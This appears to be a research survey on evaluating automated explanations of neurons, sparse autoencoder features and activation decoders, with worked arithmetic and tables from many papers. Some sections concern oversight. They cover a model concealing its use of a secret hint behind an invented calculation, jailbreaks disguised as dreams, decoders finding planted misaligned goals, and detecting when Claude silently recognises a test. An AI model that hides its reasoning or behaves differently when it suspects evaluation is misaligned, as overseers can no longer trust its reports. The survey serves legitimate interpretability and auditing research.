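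Five random excerpts are also too few to reliably reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on one text in a thousand, and its description is true of one text in twenty. The description is 50 times too broad, but there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five random excerpts fits it. The top excerpts can still expose the error if they contain words that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, but they are a narrow selection. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has argued that simulation scoring favours broad descriptions, and has developed alternative scores.

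Researchers can avoid this by scoring on a full range of inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on image models, computes the correlation over an entire test split of 10,000 inputs. This is easier with images than with text because a neuron has one activation per image. With text, the simulator has to predict activations for thousands of tokens, and nearly all of those activations are zero.

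### How researchers use the score now

Simulation is still a standard check. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as part of the typical procedure for labelling features. Researchers have also adapted it to images. *LINE* (2026) uses SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, as the simulator. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) scores features of image models on only ten held-out images each. Its average scores for one type of sparse autoencoder ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the dataset, and the paper warns that with so few images, a real but modest correlation can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

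Some newer systems use the score to improve descriptions as they write them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and writes a description for each. It then revises each description for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o reads the earlier versions and their scores and writes eight new candidates. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acts as the simulator, as it did for Transluce.

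The revisions raised the average score by between 0.05 and 0.10 in all 12 layers that Liu and colleagues tested across three language models. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Some of that gain may come from selecting descriptions that scored well by chance. Liu and colleagues define the score on a validation split, and the system chooses its revisions by their scores on held-out texts. If the final scores came from those same texts, choosing among up to 40 candidates would have inflated them, and the Transluce result suggests that this can add about 0.04. Scoring the finished descriptions on a third set of texts, with a simulator that wasn't used in the revisions, would show how much of the gain is real.

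Transluce's later work shows that this score can disagree with other measures. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, using labels from the public database Neuronpedia as the correct answers. They scored each description by the correlation from a simulator trained with the 2024 recipe, and by another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely it matched the Neuronpedia label.

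| Source of the description | Simulation score | Match with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on labels | 0.451 | 0.762 |
| Neuronpedia label itself | 0.433 | 1 |
| Untrained model, best of five attempts | 0.364 | 0.401 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 0.337 | 0.585 |

The trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned to imitate. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels, and they found clear examples. One feature fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label describes technical terms. The model may have learned what most labels have in common and so avoided some of their individual mistakes. It may also have learned to write phrases that the simulator predicts well from, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

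The bottom two rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. A label borrowed from a similar feature matches the correct label more closely, but the untrained model's description predicts the activations better.

Scores for individual features may also be less stable than averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same sparse autoencoder features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score, and about 0 if a feature's scores differ from one another as much as from other features' scores.

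| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.860 | 0.930 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Collection of texts | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Random draw of activating excerpts | −0.021 | −0.049 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its score, which suggests that the simulator's predictions depend more on the description's meaning than on its exact wording. But the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw of excerpts overlapped with the top ten on another draw from the same collection no more than they would by chance.

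This looks very different from the close agreement that Choi and colleagues found between their validation and test splits, but the procedures differ enough that both results could be right. Choi and colleagues used the 20 strongest excerpts from each of two huge splits, which are likely to resemble each other, and their sequences were up to 95 tokens long. Van der Ben and colleagues drew activating excerpts at random from 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens and prompted Gemini Flash to act as the simulator. They also studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Given their result, anyone who picks out a few features for their high scores should still first score them again on newly drawn excerpts.

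## Neuron descriptions that score well but are wrong

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word 'stop'". The description leaves out the "don't" condition, but it can still get a perfect simulation score if every "stop" in the test follows "don't".

Take a test of ten tokens in which the neuron fires twice, both times on the "stop" in "don't stop". Following the description, the simulator predicts 1 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else:

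| Test | Fits and fires | Fits but silent | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other "stop" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Two more, as in "bus stop" | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.61 |

"Bus stop" is a near miss, a text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. In the second test, recall is still 100% but precision is only 50%. When firing is rare and all the values are 0 or 1, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall). Even on a large, representative sample of text, a description with 100% recall and 50% precision can score about 0.71. Transluce's descriptions averaged 0.61 in a comparison with a human expert.

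### Testing the phrases a description covers

OpenAI scored each description on ten excerpts, five with high activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random excerpts does, and the description will probably get a perfect score.

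Huang and colleagues therefore built their test from the descriptions. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had an OpenAI score of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. If the neuron did not activate on the phrase, the description's prediction was false. To find what the descriptions left out, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the others.

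Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's descriptions contained real information. But even though these were the best-scoring 0.6% of all the descriptions, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the phrases that fitted their descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

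Among the 300, a higher OpenAI score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but the OpenAI scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The precision of 0.64 weights common and rare listed phrases equally, so it does not measure how often matching texts in ordinary writing activate the neuron. Any activation above zero counted as firing, so some of the missed cases may have been very weak activations.

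Part of the problem is ambiguous wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a description like "pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear which foods it excludes. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks.

### Yes-or-no scores

EleutherAI's alternatives to simulation treat a description as a classifier. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, point out that a sparse autoencoder feature is silent on nearly all text, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. Two of their scores are now common:

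- Detection: a language model reads the description and five texts at a time, and marks the texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the model sees texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature.

The test for each feature uses 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. These texts include weak activations, which a test on top excerpts leaves out. With Llama 70B as the judge, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

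When two scores for a description disagree, the difference helps locate the fault. The description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", written for a feature of the model Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it was specific enough about which tokens activate the feature but too vague about the sentences in which they do. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

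Neither score would expose the error in "the word 'stop'". If "stop" appears in one text in 200 and the neuron fires on a tenth of those, then out of 100 randomly chosen texts on which the neuron is silent, fewer than one on average will contain "stop". The description would get about 99.8% of the test right, even though the neuron stays silent on nine out of ten ordinary texts that contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest taking the silent texts from those that activate similar features, so that the test would include near misses.

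Researchers still normally test descriptions against random texts on which the neuron is silent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, scores descriptions of 100 neurons on ten active and ten silent examples each. The descriptions average 0.866 for the new model and 0.667 for an ordinary dense model of the same width. This is good evidence that descriptions of the new model's neurons better distinguish firing texts from random ones. But with ten silent examples, the chance of including even one near miss for the "stop" neuron is about 4%.

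### Making a description worse on purpose

A good measure's score should drop when a description gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 measures this way in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using real neurons in image and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. They started with labels recording which inputs contain the right concept. In the "missing labels" test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the "extra labels" test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if it were too broad. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every version of both tests.

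The arithmetic shows why some measures fail. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 texts. The broad description below fits those 100 and 100 others, and the narrow one fits only 50 of the 100:

| Measure | Right description | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

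Balanced accuracy averages the share of firing texts and the share of silent texts that the description gets right. Detection measures the same thing when it uses equal numbers of firing and silent texts. Balanced accuracy hardly changes for the broad description, because that description gets only 100 of the 99,900 silent texts wrong.

Only five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of texts where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Correlation passed only when the inputs were a uniform random sample. With the mixture of top and random inputs that OpenAI used, the correlation score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues compare this to measuring recall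 alone, because half the inputs in such a test strongly activate the neuron.

Most of the failures occur because the neurons rarely fire. For neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test. So a measure such as AUROC, which failed here, can still be a sensible choice for comparing two image sets of similar size, as VisDiff does.

Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so the researchers also replaced the random extra labels with broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", and got nearly identical results. They call the tests a minimum requirement. A measure that passes can still mislead if the verifier's labels are wrong or the sample contains too few firings.

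Researchers mix in the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly to avoid that last problem. A less biased way is to oversample texts that are likely to make the neuron fire, along with near misses, then weight each text to correct for how often it would have appeared in a random sample.

Scores from top excerpts may still rank methods correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its descriptions on random fragments only. The scores were significantly lower, but the sparse autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

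When the proposer sees only top excerpts, it tends to make the opposite error and write a description that is too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations* compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. Crowd workers marked whether each described concept was present in 90 images per neuron, with two workers per image, at a total cost of $720. The best method probably won because it is the only one that fits descriptions to the whole range of activations. Correlations were lower with the workers' labels than with an automatic verifier's, but the methods ranked in the same order.

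Paulo and colleagues saw both errors in text. When their proposer read only the top excerpts for one feature, it described buffers that separate or protect things, and the description scored 0.74 on detection. When it read excerpts from the whole range, its description also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the proposer missed the pattern when given the wider sample. It described prepositions and articles instead, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

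### Good scores from random networks

A description that correctly predicts when a feature fires may reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the trained models and from versions with random weights, then used fuzzing to score 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained one, but for the smallest models the random versions scored relatively poorly.

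A network with random weights still treats the same word the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word. One feature of an untrained Pythia fired on "papers" in texts about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. The description correctly identified the word but added that it refers to written documents, a meaning an untrained network could not have learned. To confirm that this consistency was necessary, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

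They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread across tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ. It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "papers" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight words. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, so both measures together separate learned features from word detectors better than fuzzing alone.

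Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's internal state. The various controls gave very different results:

| Study | Random part | Trained part | Result |
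|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Language model | Autoencoder | Fuzzing overlaps with the trained model's (Pythia-6.9B) |
| Paulo and colleagues | Whole autoencoder | Language model | Median fuzzing score 0.55, against 0.76 when trained |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Encoder directions | Language model, decoder, firing thresholds | About 30% of features score above 0.7 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Starting decoder directions | Language model, encoder, limited decoder changes | Average 0.88, against 0.90 when fully trained |

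The autoencoder in the last row, the most striking of the results, was far from random. Its encoder trained freely, and each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, it can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore move each feature a long way towards something meaningful.

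Neither study shows that trained features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues say their result criticizes the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders themselves. A high average score is evidence that a method has found what a model learned only if a random version scores clearly lower on the same measure.

### Whether the neuron affects the output

A neuron can fire reliably on years without the model using it to calculate with years. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. The researchers would replace a neuron's activation on that prompt with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model used that neuron to represent the year, its answer would change to 2001.

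They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together account for 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of a matching OpenAI description, by how selectively they fired on words for the concept, and at random. They then swapped the top 1% of neurons, the top 6% and so on, up to all of them. Except for numbers, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by how selectively they fired worked far better.

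The researchers never found a task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. This may be partly because individual neurons are too small a unit, in which case no description of one could pass. But size can't be the whole explanation, because ranking the same neurons by selective firing did find groups with an effect.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. This is lenient. If a feature responds only to "don't stop", the description "the word 'stop'" would pass if just one of the first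 five sentences happened to contain "don't stop". For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model being studied wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked Gemini which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

They compared descriptions written from activating excerpts with descriptions written from the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output. Each cell gives the percentage that passed the input test, then the output test:

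| Basis of the description | Gemma-2 2B, autoencoder features | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with high activations | 56.6 / 49.2 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Transluce's published descriptions | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Tokens the feature promotes | 50.1 / 56.5 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Excerpts and promoted tokens together | 66.9 / 52.0 | 86.7 / 40.7 |

Transluce's descriptions, which Choi and colleagues chose by simulation score, did best on the input test but were less than six points above chance on the output test. No method got above 46% on the output test, probably largely because one neuron changes the text so little.

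Output-based descriptions did not always do better on the output test. For autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions based on excerpts passed it 71.8% of the time, and descriptions based on promoted tokens passed it 64.2%.

Sometimes both kinds of description are correct but incomplete. One feature fires on texts about bidding and competition, and it makes the model more likely to write "war", as in "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand 100 pairs of descriptions that had all passed both tests. In 41% of the pairs the descriptions were similar, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In the rest, one description was a more general version of the other, or the two described different aspects of the same feature.

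Paulo and colleagues also have an output score, which measures how much more probable a language model finds a description after reading text written with the feature strengthened. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher output scores on average. One of them had no simple pattern in its inputs but made its model write words about reputation. A low input-based score therefore does not prove that a feature has no simple description.

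### From a predictive neuron to a weak description

When researchers use neurons to study data, a loose description has another cost. The limit that Movva and colleagues proved shows how much of a neuron's separation (the difference in average outcome between texts where it fires and texts where it doesn't) the description might lose. When the neuron and the concept are both rare, it is roughly:

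Separation of the description ≥ separation of the neuron − (1 − the lower of precision and recall)

If a neuron has a separation of 0.26 and the lower of precision and recall is 0.8, the description's guaranteed minimum separation is only about 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06.

An invented example reaches that limit. A neuron fires on 100 headlines, and 76 of them win their click tests, compared with half of all other headlines. The neuron's description fits 80 of the 100. The 20 it misses are all winners, so 56 of the 80 win. The description also fits 20 headlines on which the neuron doesn't fire, and all of those lose. In total, 56 of the 100 headlines that fit the description win, just six points above the 50% rate for headlines on which the neuron doesn't fire.

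Such a bad result is unlikely. If the missed headlines win as often as the others that activate the neuron, and the near misses win half the time, the description keeps 80% of the separation, or about 0.21. The risk is greatest when the near misses differ systematically from the real cases, as they might if "don't stop" attracts readers and "stop" discourages them.

The precision in the formula has to be measured on ordinary texts. In the "stop" example, a test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts would show a precision of 99.6%, when the real figure is 10%. Researchers can avoid relying on the guarantee by measuring the description's own separation on held-out texts, as Movva and colleagues do before they report a finding.

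### When a rough description is enough

Huang and colleagues concede that OpenAI's descriptions can help people explore hypotheses about a model, despite the error rates. Someone looking for neurons that respond to legal language can't read excerpts for hundreds of thousands of them. A list of 50 candidates is useful even if 30 are wrong, provided that someone checks each one and the checks are quick.

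This defence fails if the conclusion depends on what the search did not find. With a recall of 0.50, half of the phrases that activate a neuron don't match its description. A search of the descriptions can miss neurons that respond to legal language, so an empty result is poor evidence that none exist.

Wrong descriptions are easier to defend in data analysis. Suppose a unit responds to "don't stop", its description is "mentions stopping", and headlines that mention stopping do get more clicks in held-out data. The finding about headlines is true even though the description of the unit is wrong, since the unit was used only to suggest the hypothesis. A bad description may lead researchers to miss a better finding, but it can't make a false finding pass a sound test on the texts themselves.

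Correlation works least well for choosing which features to alter. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show mathematically in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine the effect of altering a feature. Altering one feature can produce a combination of activations that no ordinary prompt produces, and two models that agree on every ordinary prompt may respond differently to that combination.

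In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose that example after their main analysis, but correlation also predicted effects poorly in the overall results. Across four pairs of a model and a sparse autoencoder, it gave the right direction of change for 17% to 35% of the features they switched off. These predictions used activations only at the last token, so they implied no change for features active only on earlier tokens, which probably explains part of the low accuracy.

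Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, were right in 91% to 97% of cases. Computing the gradients takes only one extra backward pass per prompt, so a researcher can use descriptions to shortlist features and gradients to decide which of those are worth altering.

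## Checking text decoded directly from a model's activations

A neuron's description covers one unit, but a language model's behaviour usually depends on many. Researchers have therefore trained language models, called decoders, to take in a whole layer's activations and describe them in English. A user might ask a decoder what persona a chatbot has adopted, or read its summary of the activations.

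Text decoded from activations is harder to check than a description of a dataset. People can check "mentions lack of legroom" against each airline review and count the reviews that fit. "The model suspects that this is a test" describes one model at one moment, so there is nothing to count. It also doesn't predict when a particular neuron will fire, so a simulation score can't test it. Researchers mostly test decoders by setting up cases where they already know something the activations should contain, much as they plant known differences between datasets.

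### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) at Berkeley trained a decoder to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They recorded the activations at layer 15 and had OpenAI's o1-preview write questions and answers about the behaviour the instruction called for, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The dataset in the paper's 2026 version has 16,732 examples.

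The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the activations h, then a question q, and training adjusts it to minimise:

−log p(answer | h, q)

This makes the reference answer as probable as possible. But the reference answer describes the instruction, and Pan and colleagues found that models did not always follow their instructions, so the researchers made the instructions more emphatic and had a stronger model write some of the dialogues.

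A decoder could also answer correctly just by picking out the word "pirate" from the activations at that word. To prevent this, the researchers left out the instruction's activations in some training examples and supplied only the request's. The request's activations still contain some information about the instruction, because a language model passes information from earlier words to later ones.

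The decoder was tested on a target model that had been told to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters. The decoder saw only the activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to pick the persona from the list. For comparison, GPT-4 also picked a persona after reading the whole dialogue, including the target model's replies. A method that led to a wrong choice could try again with another dialogue. The decoder's accuracy was 100% on a mixed list and 92% on a harder list containing only scientists, which was 2.7 and 18.7 percentage points higher than the accuracy of GPT-4 reading the dialogue.

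This test is well designed because the user's requests were the same for every persona, so they gave no clue to the answer. The decoder must have found the persona in the activations. But the researchers had typed the persona into the prompt, so the result shows that a decoder can recover hidden text, which is easier than reporting a belief or plan that nobody wrote down.

In a second test, the decoder had to answer factual questions, such as naming the country's currency when given the activations for "the World Cup winner Italy". It averaged 70% over six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) and 32% for Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without training it to read them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may hallucinate, but argue that it could not have scored so well if it did. Their argument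 holds only if the decoder had to get the right answers from the activations.

### Comparing the decoder with a model that sees only the text

Text decoded from a model's activations may include information that did not come from those activations. A decoder that recovers the word "Italy" can supply "euro" from its own training, whether or not the target model's activations represented the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by putting the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that received the input text but no activations. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave the ordinary copy that reconstruction instead of the original.

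| What the answering model receives | Average accuracy, six kinds of fact |
|---|---|
| Activations (decoder trained on LatentQA data) | 64% |
| Original text | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from activations | 64% |

With another model, Ministral-8B, the text alone scored 68%, against 61% for the decoder. The decoder must have used the activations, since it had no other way to learn that the phrase was about Italy. But these results show that the test can't distinguish a decoder that reads the target model's knowledge from one that reads only the topic and fills in the rest.

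To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave the target model knowledge that only it had. They invented people, wrote biographies and interviews containing details such as each person's country and favourite food, and trained the target model, but not the decoder, on these texts. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes.

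| Attributes | Text only | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

The decoder probably leads in the first row partly because its answers were shorter and the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens. When the names no longer hinted at the attributes, the decoder recovered almost none of them. When it read activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, because it was guessing from the names.

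The zeros in the last row come from a very demanding test, since the decoder could only succeed by producing words it had never seen. The shuffled version avoids this problem. In both versions, though, the model may not retrieve a person's favourite food until someone asks about it, and no decoder can find the food in the activations before then. On a larger set of made-up people, even a linear probe trained for the purpose averaged only 25%, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. The experiment is therefore better evidence about facts a model has stored than about information it is using at that moment.

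Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training the decoder but not the target model on the made-up people. The decoder still gave the right attribute 27% of the time on average. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but none can have come from information stored in the target model. For someone auditing a model, this is arguably the worse error, because the decoder reports information that the model doesn't contain.

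Other decoders may do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises earlier decoders for narrow training and narrow tests, and trains its own on a wider range of tasks. Its authors report in a summary that these decoders uncovered secret knowledge and misaligned goals that fine-tuning had put into a model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports failing to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained decoder, though Li and colleagues trained a working version of their own.

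### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce's system forces the information through a list of concepts that people can inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split passages of web text into three segments of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the first two. For each token in the middle segment, an encoder reduces the activations to the 16 strongest of 32,768 possible concepts. A decoder sees only those concepts and has to predict the last segment. If E(a) is the encoder's output and sₜ is the t-th token of the last segment, training minimises:

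−Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a))

This needs no human labels, so the researchers could train on 72 million tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as the user's job. On gender and age, which were not covered in that training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received all the activations.

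The training objective rewards anything that helps predict the next words, including the topic of the passage. It therefore takes tests to show whether the decoder reports anything beyond what is in the text, and some tests show this better than others.

In one test, the user asks for a very large prime number and includes a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked afterwards whether it used a shortcut, Llama tends to make up a clever calculation, while the decoders often mention the secret hint. Huang and colleagues had established separately that Llama couldn't answer without the hint, so the decoders were right. But the decoders read activations from the user's message, which contains the hint, and one LatentQA response even quoted the number. The decoders might have said the same about a model that was given the hint but didn't use it.

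In the jailbreak test, Huang and colleagues used disguised requests to trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, then checked whether the decoder mentioned the harmful action. For requests disguised as a dream, it did so 50% of the time. Every other method stayed below 30%, including a text-based one in which they showed Llama the transcript and asked what had happened. On another type of jailbreak, removing the decoder's 16-concept limit more than tripled its score, because the limit had discarded so much information.

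A third test has the best control. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. The user's message was just "Hi," so the text couldn't reveal the answer. The new decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, although an artificially injected concept may be easier to detect than a naturally occurring thought.

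Users can also compare the decoder's answers with the concepts behind them. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually mentions the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder's answers attributed the refusal to worry about legal liability. Huang and colleagues found a law-related concept among the most active ones in 48 of 50 refusals, and call this independent evidence.

This concept gives only limited support for the decoder's answer. Its description begins with "tokens like '.'" before it mentions legal contexts, so it may have been active because of a full stop. The decoder also bases its answers on these concepts, so some agreement is unsurprising. A useful control would count how often the concept appears for harmless requests with the same punctuation.

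A claim about arithmetic has better support. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what the model was considering. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had shown that suppressing date neurons corrects the mistake, which is evidence that these neurons help cause it.

### Turning activations into text and back

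Both of those systems need someone to ask a question. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) write a description without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report:

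Variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation, and 1 if it recovers every activation exactly. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to good reconstructions, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

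Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the decoded texts on five tasks with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They point out that a model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so they use them only to compare NLAs with one another.

To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 detects that it is being evaluated, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its own words.

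A transcript is flagged if any of its 50 decoded texts mentions a test, so even rare mistakes can affect the results. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test once in every 1,000 texts, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The researchers therefore rely on changes in the rate. The rate fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they artificially strengthened or weakened Claude's internal signal of being tested. The second result is more informative because the prompts stayed the same. A decoder that only recovered the prompt's text could produce the first result, since the rewritten prompts look less like a benchmark.

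### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer, which turns activations into text, wrote "Paris" whenever the activations were about London and "London" whenever they were about Paris. The reconstructor, which turns the text back into activations, would learn the swap and recover the activations perfectly, even though every such text was false.

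Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning of the words, not their exact form. But this check would miss the swap between Paris and London, because a translation would preserve the error.

Real NLAs make false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. These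 findings all concern claims about the input, which researchers can check by reading it, but nobody has an equivalent way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

The reconstruction score can also be misleadingly high when all activations point in similar directions, because even a poor reconstruction will then look close to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations. If mismatched pairs have an average similarity of 0.6, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.8 is halfway from chance to perfect, since (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

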